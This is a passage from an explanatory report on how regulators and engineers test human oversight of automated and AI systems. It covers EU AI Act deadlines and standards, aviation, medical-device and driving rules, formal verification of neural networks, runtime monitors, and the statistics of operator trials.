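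An employer can probably comply by offering a suitable course without checking what anyone learned. The old duty would have been hard to enforce because no one had defined a sufficient level, and the new one is more realistic for a small firm whose staff use a chatbot. However, compliance with Article 4 is now very weak evidence of human control. Deployers of high-risk systems still have the stricter duty in Article 26(2) to assign competent people.

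### New dates and unfinished standards

The Omnibus also postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027.

Late standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows a harmonised standard (a European standard written at the Commission's request and cited in the EU's Official Journal) is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline with updates to October 2026, records that the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the requested standards, on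 quality management. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the Commission had wanted the high-risk rules to start only after it confirmed that standards were available, but lawmakers preferred fixed dates. The duty to make oversight effective could therefore begin before there is an agreed way to test for it.

*AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards institute DIN, gives the publication date of the draft standard on oversight, prEN 18229-3, as 7 August 2026 and the end of public comment as 7 October. DIN's contents list for the draft has headings on the reaction timeframe, overload, testing for automation bias, reaching a safe state and the independence of biometric reviewers. It also separates continuous monitoring from intervention after an alert and from review after the event, and includes a clause for cases where people cannot technically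 intervene in real time.

These are the right subjects, and a clause on reaction time could bring something like the time condition into European practice. But BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework. Part 3* makes clear that the standard is meant for every sector, so it is unlikely to state how many bad rankings a recruiter must catch or how fast a plant operator must react. It can probably only require each provider to choose such figures and justify them. It is also written mainly for organisations that put systems on the market, so it largely doesn't cover the deployer's choice of staff.

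To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that a draft can skip the formal vote if it gets a positive result at the comment stage. Drafters would then address the comments in the next version, so an objection that a test is too vague could go unaddressed until after the first edition is in use. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission to make the standard-setting more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

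Until the standard is ready, providers have to design their own tests or use informal guidance. AESIA's non-binding guide includes a self-assessment questionnaire. One of its measures for raising awareness is a "forced error". If a deployer planted wrong outputs and recorded how many its staff caught, the exercise would also serve as a test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) expects methods to range from checklists to empirical tests.

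### Aircraft: rule 25.1302

Most of the AI Act, including Article 14, does not apply directly to aircraft or cars, which have their own approval systems. For large aeroplanes, the central rule on equipment that pilots use is 25.1302. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) introduced it in 2007, and the FAA adopted its own version in 2013.

The manufacturer must show that qualified crew members, trained on the equipment, can safely perform all the tasks its intended function requires. The rule covers each piece of equipment alone and in combination with the rest of the flight deck. Crews must have the controls and information they need, in a form that suits the urgency of the task. Where safety depends on it, they must be able to see the effects of their actions. The equipment's behaviour must be "predictable and unambiguous" and must allow the crew to intervene in a way that suits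 the task. As far as practicable, the equipment must also help crews manage errors they can reasonably be expected to make. This last requirement excludes malicious or reckless acts and errors of skill in manual flying.

Rule 25.1302 is therefore about human performance. A working disconnect button would not satisfy it if trained crews couldn't tell when to press it. Suppose a new autopilot mode switches itself off under certain conditions and shows this only by changing a small green label. The manufacturer might put crews in a simulator, trigger the switch-off during a busy approach and record whether they notice before the aircraft leaves its path. If several crews don't notice in time, the label needs redesigning, even if it meets its specification.

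The manufacturer does not have to run such a trial for every control. Official guidance also accepts analysis, a description of the design or a comparison with approved equipment, and expects closer scrutiny where a system is new, complex or closely tied to others. This is sensible for a familiar radio panel but carries a risk for automation, because a manufacturer that presents a new function as a small change to an old one may be able to submit less evidence about crews.

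The rule sets no pass rate either, and simulator trials are usually small. If all 12 crews in a trial notice the change of mode, the result rules out only failure rates above about 22%, by the same arithmetic as for the 30 clean weapon trials. Such a trial can expose a bad display, but it is too small to show that crews will almost never miss the change in millions of flights.

The manufacturer gathers the evidence, and EASA or the FAA decides whether it is sufficient. The FAA can delegate some of these decisions to authorised staff at the manufacturer, so the check is not always fully independent. Since the rule assumes trained crews, the authorities separately evaluate the training that pilots need for each aircraft type.

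### Medical devices: evidence about use errors

Medical regulators concentrate on mistakes in using a device. EU law requires the maker to reduce the risks of use error as far as possible, taking into account the users' knowledge, training and surroundings. The international standard IEC 62366-1 sets out a process for doing this, in which the maker describes the users and the setting, identifies situations where a mistake could cause harm, improves the design through early trials and then evaluates the final version with representative users. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued similar guidance in 2016, centred on "critical tasks", in which an error could cause serious harm.

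Both the standard and the guidance require the maker to examine individual errors rather than rely on an average score. Suppose 14 of 15 nurses program an infusion pump correctly and one enters ten times the intended dose. Even with a 93% success rate, the maker has to find out why the error happened, whether a different screen would prevent it and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A single failure can reveal a flaw, such as a decimal point that is hard to see, which would affect thousands of nurses.

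The maker usually runs these tests or pays a contractor to do so. The FDA reviews the results for devices whose approval depends on them. In the EU, a notified body examines the file for medium- and high-risk devices, while makers of most low-risk devices declare compliance themselves.

Usability testing thus gives direct evidence of human performance, but mostly of how well people operate a device. A radiologist can operate an AI scan reader perfectly and still overlook a tumour that the AI has missed. An assessor would find that weakness only if the maker treated it as a possible use error and included such cases in the test. The AI Act's oversight duty could prompt makers to do this. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing product law protects people well enough for the Act's requirements to be limited.

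### Driving: ten seconds to take over

Some cars can drive themselves on a motorway, and the user is not expected to drive until the car signals them to take over. UN Regulation 157 has covered such systems since 2021. It first applied to lane keeping at up to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h.

When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a "transition demand", with warnings that must become stronger within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on. It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting this manoeuvre, except after a severe failure. If the system can foresee an event that requires the driver, such as the end of the motorway, it must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before reaching it.

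At 130 km/h a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds. If it then brakes steadily at 4 metres per second squared, the regulation's normal limit for the manoeuvre, it needs another 9 seconds and about 160 metres to stop. Meanwhile the system must keep driving and deal with any imminent collision. The ten seconds are therefore time the car must give the driver, and do not show that drivers need no more.

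The regulation also requires the car to check that a driver is available. The driver must be in the seat with the belt fastened, and at least two signs, such as blinking, head movement or use of the controls, must each have confirmed the driver's availability within the last 30 seconds. If they haven't, the car warns the driver and issues a transition demand after at most 15 seconds of warning. A driver absorbed in a film can pass this check, so passing it doesn't show that the driver knows what the traffic is doing.

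A national authority approves the system after a technical service (an independent or government test body) has tested the car and audited the maker's safety documents. These tests establish that the warnings, the monitoring and the fallback work. The regulation does not require a minimum share of ordinary drivers to take over successfully. It uses a model of a competent driver, who perceives a risk in 0.4 seconds and starts braking 0.75 seconds later, to set a standard for the car. When another vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid collisions that this driver could have avoided.

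### The 2026 driving rules and the safety case

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum in Geneva adopted rules for systems that can do all the driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, while a parallel Global Technical Regulation also suits countries such as the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the rules take effect in late July 2026, but The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. January is more likely for Regulation No. 185, because governments normally have six months to object to a new UN Regulation. The Global Technical Regulation needs national legislation before it binds anyone.

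Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts depend more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring of vehicles in use than on strict tests with pass marks, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. Makers must still test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. In the safety case, they explain why the combined results mean that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk.

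A safety case consists of a claim, an argument and evidence. For a car that can hand control back, the claim might be that handovers do not expose anyone to unreasonable risk. The argument might be that either the driver takes over within ten seconds or the car stops without being hit. The evidence might be a simulator study in which 4% of ordinary drivers failed to respond in time, and traffic data suggesting that one such stop in 5,000 leads to a collision. Multiplying the two gives eight collisions per million handovers, which the maker would compare with a limit chosen beforehand. (The figures are invented.)

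Writing the argument out lets critics challenge it. Fog may both make handovers more frequent and make a stopped car more dangerous, so the average rates may be too low for handovers in fog. The argument also counts every driver who responds in time as a success, even one who takes the wheel after three seconds, swerves into the next lane and causes a crash. The maker would also need to show that drivers drive safely after taking over, which would require measuring their steering and braking.

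A maker can also write a safety case to justify a decision it has already taken. In 2006 a fire destroyed a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan and killed 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that caused the loss. People working on the safety case had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway after 30 years of service. An independent assessor therefore has to check the evidence in the file and look for evidence that the maker left out.

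How much the new UN rules will require about people depends partly on guidance that was still a draft in spring 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes the guidance as help with evidence for manufacturers and authorities, and a related draft has a section on how the system and its users interact. China plans to go further in its own mandatory standards, with stronger requirements for user training and information to prevent misuse, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). Training passengers would do little in a driverless taxi, where any human control would lie with remote staff. The safety case would have to cover the speed and workload of those staff.

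## Mathematical proof and runtime monitors

Formal verification can cover every situation in a mathematical description of a system, whereas a test covers only the situations that testers stage. An engineer writes the description, called a model, and states in logic a property that must always hold. A computer then searches all the model's possible behaviours, or constructs a proof about them. It either confirms the property or produces a counterexample, which is a sequence of events that violates the property.

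### A stop command that disappears

Suppose a remote operator supervises a self-driving factory cart that follows these rules:

| Mode | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | The sensors become unsure of the route | Handover |
| Automatic or manual | The operator sends a stop command | Stopped, one second later |
| Handover | The operator takes hold of the joystick | Manual |
| Handover | Four seconds pass and nobody takes the joystick | Stopped, one second later |
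| Handover | The operator sends a stop command | The software stores the command until the handover ends |
| Manual | The operator gives control back | Automatic |

Nothing interrupts the cart once it has begun to stop. The software also deletes all stored commands when it enters manual mode, so that an old route instruction can't move the cart while a person is driving it.

The property is that a stop command always leads to "stopped" within five seconds. In logical notation:

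*□ (stop command → ◇≤5 s stopped)*

The square means "at every moment" and the diamond means "at some point within the next five seconds".

The checking program starts in automatic mode, applies every rule that could apply, records each new situation and repeats this until no new ones appear. If time advances in whole seconds, a situation consists of the mode, the handover clock, the time since the stop command, whether the software has stored a command and whether the cart is braking. These can combine in at most 560 ways. A tester who tried every sequence of events would face far more cases, because if any of five things can happen each second (counting "nothing"), ten seconds allow nearly ten million sequences. The search covers all of these and longer ones, because even a long sequence passes only through the same situations.

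Here the search would find a flaw:

1. At 0 seconds the sensors become unsure and the cart enters handover.
2. At 1 second the operator sends a stop command, which the software stores.
3. At 2 seconds the operator grabs the joystick. The cart enters manual mode and the software deletes the command.
4. At 6 seconds the cart is still in manual mode.

An alarmed operator might do this. A tester who sent the stop command during a handover and then waited would see the cart stop in time, and would probably pass the design. The two rules that cause the problem are each sensible alone. The engineer could fix the design by making a stop command take effect at once in every mode, and then run the search again.

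The model also assumes that the cart takes one second to stop. If a heavy load on a wet floor makes it take seven, the proof still holds for the model but not for the cart, so someone has to measure the cart's actual stopping time. Such a proof covers only one part of the time condition for human control, the time the system takes to respond.

### Autopilot modes that surprise pilots

The cart's operator would have believed that the stop command still counted. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) showed how to search for such mismatches between a system and its operator's beliefs with model checking, the kind of exhaustive search used in the cart example. The paper's case came from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators.

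One captain, cleared to climb to 5,000 feet, set that altitude, which armed the autopilot to level off there. Some way above 4,000 feet, the autopilot switched by itself to a levelling-off mode, which disarmed the altitude setting. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. This cancelled the levelling-off and, with the altitude setting disarmed, nothing would stop the climb. The aircraft went through 5,000 feet at about 4,000 feet a minute and levelled off at about 5,500 after the captain intervened. The only sign of the danger was that a small display window had changed from "ALT" to blank.

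Rushby wrote down the autopilot's modes as one set of rules and a pilot's plausible beliefs about them as another. In the pilot's version, the altitude setting stays armed until the aircraft reaches that altitude or the pilot switches it off. A search program then checked whether the two versions always agree on whether the climb will end at the chosen altitude. In 0.24 seconds it found a case where they disagree, which followed the same steps as in the simulator.

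Other researchers had proposed a repair to the design, but when Rushby put it into the model, the program found that selecting "altitude hold" now disarmed the setting without the pilot expecting it. Changing that exposed another surprise, involving a second press of the arming button. After a further change, the search found no mismatch.

Rushby then modelled a forgetful pilot, whose belief about the setting could flip at any moment, and the program found numerous errors. Rushby next added a light that showed whether the setting was armed, and had the pilot read it before every action. The program still found errors, because the pilot could forget again between actions. It found none once Rushby required the pilot's belief to be right only immediately after each of the pilot's own actions, when the pilot needs it to predict what the aircraft will do. This proves that the light gives enough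 information for that prediction, but not that tired pilots look at it. Rushby noted that the method does not address excessive demands on an operator's attention. Rushby also did not know whether the rules matched the real autopilot, so the result is evidence for the method more than for the safety of the MD-88.

The same comparison could help with training. Rushby suggested checking an instruction manual against the system it describes, or a pilot's understanding of one aircraft type against the behaviour of another. The mismatches would show what a conversion course needs to teach.

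Later researchers included more of the operator's behaviour in the proof. Bolton, Siminiceanu and Bass (2011), in *A Systematic Approach to Model Checking Human–Automation Interaction Using Task Analytic Models*, started from the task descriptions that human-factors engineers already write, which set out what operators should do and what they actually do. For the cart, the description might be "when the alarm sounds, check the camera, then either take the joystick or send a stop command". A computer can then search all combinations of the operator's steps and the machine's behaviour. Engineers can also add mistakes, such as a skipped step, to see which ones lead to danger.

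A proof of this kind shows that the property holds if operators behave in one of the ways included in the model. The model also has to be small enough to search. A review by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, describes the technique as proving things about "an appropriately scaled model" of a system. In *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013) combined the search with simulations of pilots and automation to get the advantages of both.

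### Neural networks

A neural network's behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers, called parameters, which are set by training rather than written by hand. Running the network is still only arithmetic, so it is possible to prove things about its output.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied mathematical proof to an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's developers had replaced a table of more than two gigabytes with 45 small neural networks totalling less than three megabytes. Each network received five inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and scored five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

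Each network had 300 nodes that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Once an engineer knows which nodes output zero, the rest is simple algebra, but 300 nodes allow 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex split a node into its two cases only when necessary. Often, splitting about a tenth of the nodes was enough to determine the cases for the others.

Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the networks would never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations with the other aircraft directly ahead. Checking another property took about 110 hours of computing on 41 networks and timed out on the other four. The researchers also found an input for which one network contradicted the original table, a fault that the developers planned to correct by retraining. The developers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these tests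 could not rule out faults between the tested points. Katz and colleagues did not prove that an aircraft following the advice would avoid a collision. Such a proof would also require a model of how both aircraft move.

Tools have improved a great deal since then. The best ones now calculate a range for each node's output and split the problem when the ranges are too wide. Suppose a tiny network computes max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*) for *x* between −1 and 1, and an engineer wants to prove that the result never exceeds 1.5. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so adding the ranges gives an upper limit of 2, which is too high to prove this. If the tool treats positive and negative *x* separately, one term is zero in each case, so the limit falls to 1, which proves the property.

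*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample. The main track had 24 sets of problems, up from 16 a year earlier, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

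| Property | Parameters per network | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu's advice follows given rules | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| A controlled machine stays safe throughout a range of states | 1,000–4,000 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Tiny camera movements do not change an object's label | 0.5–7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Small pixel changes do not change a photo's label (VGG-16, a large image network) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
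| The same, for vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| The same, for traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of under two minutes per problem. The size of VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, is also impressive, but the properties tested are narrow. Each concerns slight changes to one photo, sometimes to a single pixel. Where the properties involve camera movement, the movement can be as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. For traffic signs, the winning tool proved none of the properties, and in 36 of 45 cases it found a small change that made the network misread the sign.

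Transformers, the design behind today's language models, are harder to verify. The competition used deliberately small ones, whereas a large language model can have hundreds of billions of parameters. Proving something about the whole behaviour of an AI agent is therefore far beyond what has been done with these tools.

The tools also make mistakes. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding tool, came second and gave none. The competition can miss a false proof because it accepts a reported proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. This may be a real advance, but the problem setters had removed most cases with known counterexamples,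 so a false proof could easily go undetected. Ladner and colleagues want tools eventually to produce proofs that others can check. An assessor who receives a proof as evidence should ask for one that others can check, or at least for a second tool's result.

### Runtime monitors

If a controller is too complex to prove correct, engineers can instead prove properties of simpler components around it. In the Simplex architecture, an unproved controller normally runs the machine, a runtime monitor checks for unsafe conditions, and a fallback controller takes over when the monitor's switching rule requires it.

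Suppose a neural network drives the factory cart towards a wall at no more than 2 metres a second. The monitor checks the distance ten times a second, the brakes take another 0.4 seconds to engage, and they then slow the cart by 1 metre per second every second. The cart may travel for half a second before it starts to slow down, so the distance it needs is

*2 × 0.5 + 2² ÷ (2 × 1) = 1 + 2 = 3 metres*

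The switching rule is to brake whenever the wall is 3 metres away or less. An engineer can prove that a cart with this rule never hits the wall, whatever the neural network commands. The proof does not depend on how the network works, so it still holds after the network is retrained, although a system that keeps learning raises other problems.

The guarantee depends on the speed limit, the brakes and the distance sensor. If the sensor overestimates the distance by half a metre, the cart brakes half a metre late and can hit the wall at 1 metre a second. If the sensor misses a person, the monitor never triggers the brakes. The software around the network must also work. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) limits the guarantee to systems whose fallback controller and decision module both execute correctly.

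A moving obstacle requires a more complex rule. The vehicle in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calculates the region it could soon reach, and switches to its fallback if that region touches an obstacle or the region another vehicle could reach. The paper calls the design of the switching logic the key challenge. The fallback takes over too late to help if the rule is too bold, but an overcautious rule keeps stopping the machine unnecessarily, and staff may look for a way to turn the monitor off. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes this trade-off for rules that engineers calculate in advance to save computing time. These rules are only as reliable as the mathematical certificates behind them, and they become overcautious when the certificates are restrictive.

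Engineers disagree about how much they must prove beforehand. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school that relies on thorough verification of the fallback, the monitor and the switching logic. Another does not assume that the fallback is safe. Its systems calculate safe paths as they run, so they can always return to the latest one. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, also replaced advance proof of the fallback with checks during operation. In their case study, neural networks kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding even though the controllers occasionally gave unsafe commands. Engineers can then use a fallback too complex to prove safe, but the system must finish its checks in time.

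All of these methods still depend on sensors. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the idea to perception, the part of the system that interprets sensor data. Running two copies of the same trained network adds little protection, because both are likely to miss the same person. A different algorithm or type of sensor is less likely to share the fault. For example, a laser scanner that reacts to any solid object could stop the cart for someone the camera software failed to recognise.

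*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) derives each component's switching rule from explicit assumptions about its environment. Because these assumptions are written down, an inspector can check whether they still hold when the cart moves to another factory.

A monitor can prevent harm while the operator works out what is wrong. But its switch to the fallback is an automatic change of mode, like the one that surprised the MD-88 captain, so engineers should include it in the model when they check for mode confusion.

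### The limits of proof, and the case for it

A proof is only as good as the property that the engineer chose. In the Reluplex study, one property was that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst option when the other aircraft was far away and much slower. The property failed on 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that these failures later turned out to be acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The specification was wrong, but it caused only a false alarm. A specification that leaves out a danger is worse, because a system with that danger can pass verification. For example, a cart that stopped within five seconds and restarted by itself a second later would satisfy the stop property.

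Some important properties have no formal definition. Nobody can write "the system recognises a civilian" as a condition on pixels, partly because civilian status depends on what a person is doing as well as on how they look. Engineers can prove that small changes to a particular photo don't change the label a neural network gives it. But if the network has labelled a farmer with a shovel as a soldier with a rifle, the proof shows only that it will make the same mistake on slightly different photos.

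Proving that a stop command works also doesn't show that anyone will give it. Of the four conditions for effective oversight, the proof is evidence only of causal power, though a check like Rushby's can add some evidence of epistemic access.

Defenders of formal methods can accept all this and still argue that a narrow proof removes a whole class of failure. Rushby argued that searching a simplified model completely generally finds more problems than testing the real system, which explores it only partly. Rushby based this on experience with computer hardware and communication protocols, and recommended using the method alongside experiments with people, not instead of them.

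This reply is persuasive for stop commands, mode changes and fallbacks. As with the weapon trials, a tester would need about 3,000 runs without a failure to rule out the loss of one stop command in a thousand, and those runs could easily leave out an operator who grabs the joystick a second after sending the command. The proof covers that case if the software matches the model and the brakes perform as assumed, and engineers can check both conditions. The test team can then use its trials to test whether operators notice that the cart needs to stop.

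## Testing the system with its operators

An engineer can prove that a cease-fire command will always stop a gun, but testers need a crew to find out whether it will send the command in time. In a good operational test, typical users operate the system while testers deliberately introduce problems.

### An operational test, step by step

Suppose a navy is testing the gun described earlier, which defends a ship against missiles. If the gun targets a friendly aircraft while in automatic mode, its crew of three has eight seconds to stop it.

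The testers start by choosing scenarios. They might vary the number of missiles, the distance of friendly aircraft, the weather, the amount of jamming and the hour of the shift. With three levels of each, there are 243 combinations, too many to stage. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, mentions combinatorial testing as one way to reduce the number. With this method, eleven scenarios can include every pairing of two conditions, such as heavy jamming with the last hour of a shift, but they may miss a problem that appears only when three conditions coincide.

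NUREG-0711 (2012), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide to reviewing control rooms, gives detailed advice on choosing test scenarios. The scenarios should include bursts of signals after a quiet spell, conditions that cause fatigue, and problems that written procedures do not fully cover. Designers should not favour scenarios that they expect to go well, that are easy to run on a simulator or that follow a textbook accident. For the gun, the textbook case would be a lone airliner flying straight on a clear morning.

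Test crews should resemble the crews the navy will have. In control-room trials, the NRC wants licensed operators rather than instructors or engineers. It excludes members of the design organisation, people who took part in earlier evaluations and crews picked for their good performance. Participants should get much the same training as ordinary operators, without practising the test scenarios. Testers should confirm beforehand that the crews' performance has levelled off, so that they are not still learning the equipment during the trials. But crews at that level have practised recently, so their results may overstate how well a crew would perform after months without practice.

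Officers who know how the gun works then play the enemy. They might launch a decoy at the ship just as a friendly helicopter takes off from it. It makes sense to use scripted attacks for measurement, because every crew faces the same attack and the testers can compare results. It also makes sense to add some improvised attacks, which differ from trial to trial but are more likely to reveal a trick that nobody had considered.

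Developers can also adapt software to a test they have seen. The Department of Defense therefore requires independent test data that testers never share with the developers. The data must represent real operations, include kinds of examples missing from the training data, and allow for erroneous inputs.

Next, the testers inject failures. They might freeze the radar picture for ten seconds or remove the "friendly" label from an aircraft. Because they know exactly when each fault began, they can time the crew's response. They also need trials without faults, to count how often crews stop the gun when it is working correctly.

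The hardest injected failures hide the sign that operators normally rely on. The NRC gives the example of a leak between the radioactive and the clean water circuits of a reactor, combined with failed radiation monitors on the clean side. Radiation there is the main sign of such a leak. Without the monitors, operators see only slight changes in pressure and water level, which could have other causes, so they have to diagnose the leak from their understanding of the plant.

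Before the first trial, the testers write down what counts as success. The NRC separates pass/fail measures, which decide whether the design is acceptable, from diagnostic measures, which help explain the result. For the gun, the pass/fail measure could be whether firing stopped within eight seconds. Diagnostic measures could include when the crew first noticed the aircraft, what they thought it was and how heavy their workload was. If a crew fails, the testers can use the diagnostic measures to tell whether the screen, the staffing or the crew's reasoning was the problem.

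A pass mark can come from an engineering requirement, a comparison with one or more existing systems, or expert judgement. The eight seconds are an engineering requirement, because they follow from the time a shell takes to reach the aircraft. A comparison is easier to arrange, but matching the crews of the old gun proves little if they were too slow. Testers also have to measure more than the machine's performance. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) notes that technical measures of a module or system may not correlate directly with operational performance. A new classifier might identify more aircraft correctly and still make the crew slower, for example by changing its classifications more often.

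Finally, people who did not design the system score the trials. Under the NRC's guide, they may work for the same company as the designers but must never have been on the design team. Testers who hope for a good result can influence it by nodding at the right moment or scoring a doubtful case generously. Participants can distort it too, because they want the new equipment, want to please the testers or try harder when watched. Standard instructions and computer logs reduce these problems, and the NRC also wants a second group to check the analysis. The scorers should decide whether to discard a trial, say after a simulator crash, before they know how the crew did.

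### Military, nuclear and medical tests

| | US military | Nuclear control room | Medical device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the test | The service's operational test agency | The company applying for approval, through a team with no part in the design | The maker |
| Who reviews it | The Pentagon's test office, for programmes on its oversight list | The NRC | The FDA, for devices that need its review |
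| Participants | Typical military users | Licensed operators in full crews, at different staffing levels | Representative users, without company employees |
| Number | Set in the test plan | Set in the test plan | At least 15 from each distinct group of users |
| What goes wrong | Enemy action, jamming, faults | Accidents, failed sensors, lost displays | Distractions, several alarms at once, dim light |
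| Result required | Evidence that the system is effective and suitable in operation | Success on every pass/fail measure, or a correction before acceptance | No errors that could cause serious harm and that a better design could prevent |

The nuclear procedure is the strictest about planning. A company that submits its plan for review before the trials must include the detailed scenarios, the measures and the pass marks, and the NRC rejects plans that only promise to develop these later. NRC staff may also watch the trials. Directive 3000.09 allows a weapons programme to choose its pass mark after the trials, which following the nuclear practice would prevent.

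The FDA's guidance on medical devices has the most detail about individual users. If both nurses and patients will use an insulin pump, the maker needs to test it with at least 15 of each, because a patient at home may make different mistakes from a nurse. Makers often ask people to think aloud while they try an early version, but the FDA does not accept this in the final test, since people don't normally use a pump that way. Participants may look at the instructions, but the tester must not tell them to. When the test is of a defibrillator for public places, each participant gets only one attempt, because a bystander who finds someone collapsed will not have practised.

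If users make a dangerous error in the final test and the maker responds by adding a warning to the manual, the FDA wants further test data showing that the warning works. It considers design changes generally more effective than warnings or training, because users have to remember what they read or learned.

Of the three, usually only military tests have an intelligent opponent, and they may use the real equipment at sea or on a range. But their coverage of modern AI has a large gap. The Department of Defense's 2024 manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, until procedures for testing them mature. The manual therefore doesn't cover a command-and-control assistant built on a language model, although the general duty to test still applies.

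For systems within its scope, the manual requires testers to evaluate the AI together with its operators and the rest of the system. They must measure how often the system performs its tasks correctly, how often it does something unintended and how quickly it responds. The manual also calls for measuring operators' mental and physical state, which could reveal that a crew meets the eight-second limit only by working at the edge of its ability.

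### How many trials are enough

Suppose the navy wants to show that crews stop the gun in time on at least 95% of occasions. By the same arithmetic as for the clean weapon trials, it can claim this with 95% confidence after 59 independent trials without a failure, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. To claim a success rate of at least 99% with the same confidence, it needs 299 such trials. To allow for one failure and still claim 95%, it has to plan 93 trials.

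This many trials is manageable when testing a machine alone but difficult when each trial needs a new crew. Fifty-nine separate crews of three would take 177 sailors away from their ships, and 299 crews would take 897. Testers therefore tend to use a few crews many times. The trials are then no longer independent, because a sharp-eyed radar operator will help the same crew do well repeatedly, and a misunderstanding of the display may make a crew fail repeatedly.

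Statisticians correct for this with the correlation within crews, written *ρ*, which is 0 if trials by the same crew are no more alike than trials by different crews and 1 if each crew always gets the same result. If every crew does *m* trials, then *N* trials in total are worth about

*N ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)*

independent ones. With 60 trials by six crews and a correlation of 0.3, this gives 60 ÷ 3.7, or about 16. The table shows how much success the navy could claim at 95% confidence if no trial failed.

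| Crews | Trials by each crew | Total trials | Independent trials they are worth | Success rate the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 60 | 95% |
| 12 | 5 | 60 | 27 | 90% |
| 6 | 10 | 60 | 16 | 83% |
| 6 | 100 | 600 | 20 | 86% |

A report of "60 trials without a failure" could thus be consistent with a failure rate of up to 5% or up to 17%, depending on how many crews took part. Adding trials with the same six crews hardly helps, because at this correlation even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 20 independent trials. Doubling the number of crews while keeping the total at 60 trials lowers the upper limit on the failure rate from 17% to 10%.

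The formula is approximate, and it assumes a correlation of 0.3. If every trial succeeds, the results can't show whether failures cluster in particular crews, so the testers have to take the correlation from earlier tests or try several values. With so few crews, assigning scenarios at random could easily give one crew most of the hard attacks, so the NRC advises giving each crew a similar range of scenarios in a varied order. It also asks for a margin of error, because performance may vary more in real use than in the trials.

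The FDA's minimum of 15 users makes more sense as a way of finding faults than as a way of measuring a failure rate. If one user in ten makes a certain error, the chance that at least one of 15 users will make it during the test is

*1 − 0.9¹⁵ = 79%*

A test with 29 users has a 95% chance of revealing an error that one user in ten makes. If only one user in a hundred makes the error, a test with 15 users has a 14% chance of revealing it, yet about 500 of the 50,000 nurses who might use an infusion pump would be prone to it. Even if all 15 users complete the task without error, the result rules out only error rates above 18%, at 95% confidence.

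A clean result is weak evidence that serious errors are rare, even if a maker is right that earlier trials should already have removed many faults and that one dangerous error is enough to trigger an investigation.

### Failures too rare to test for

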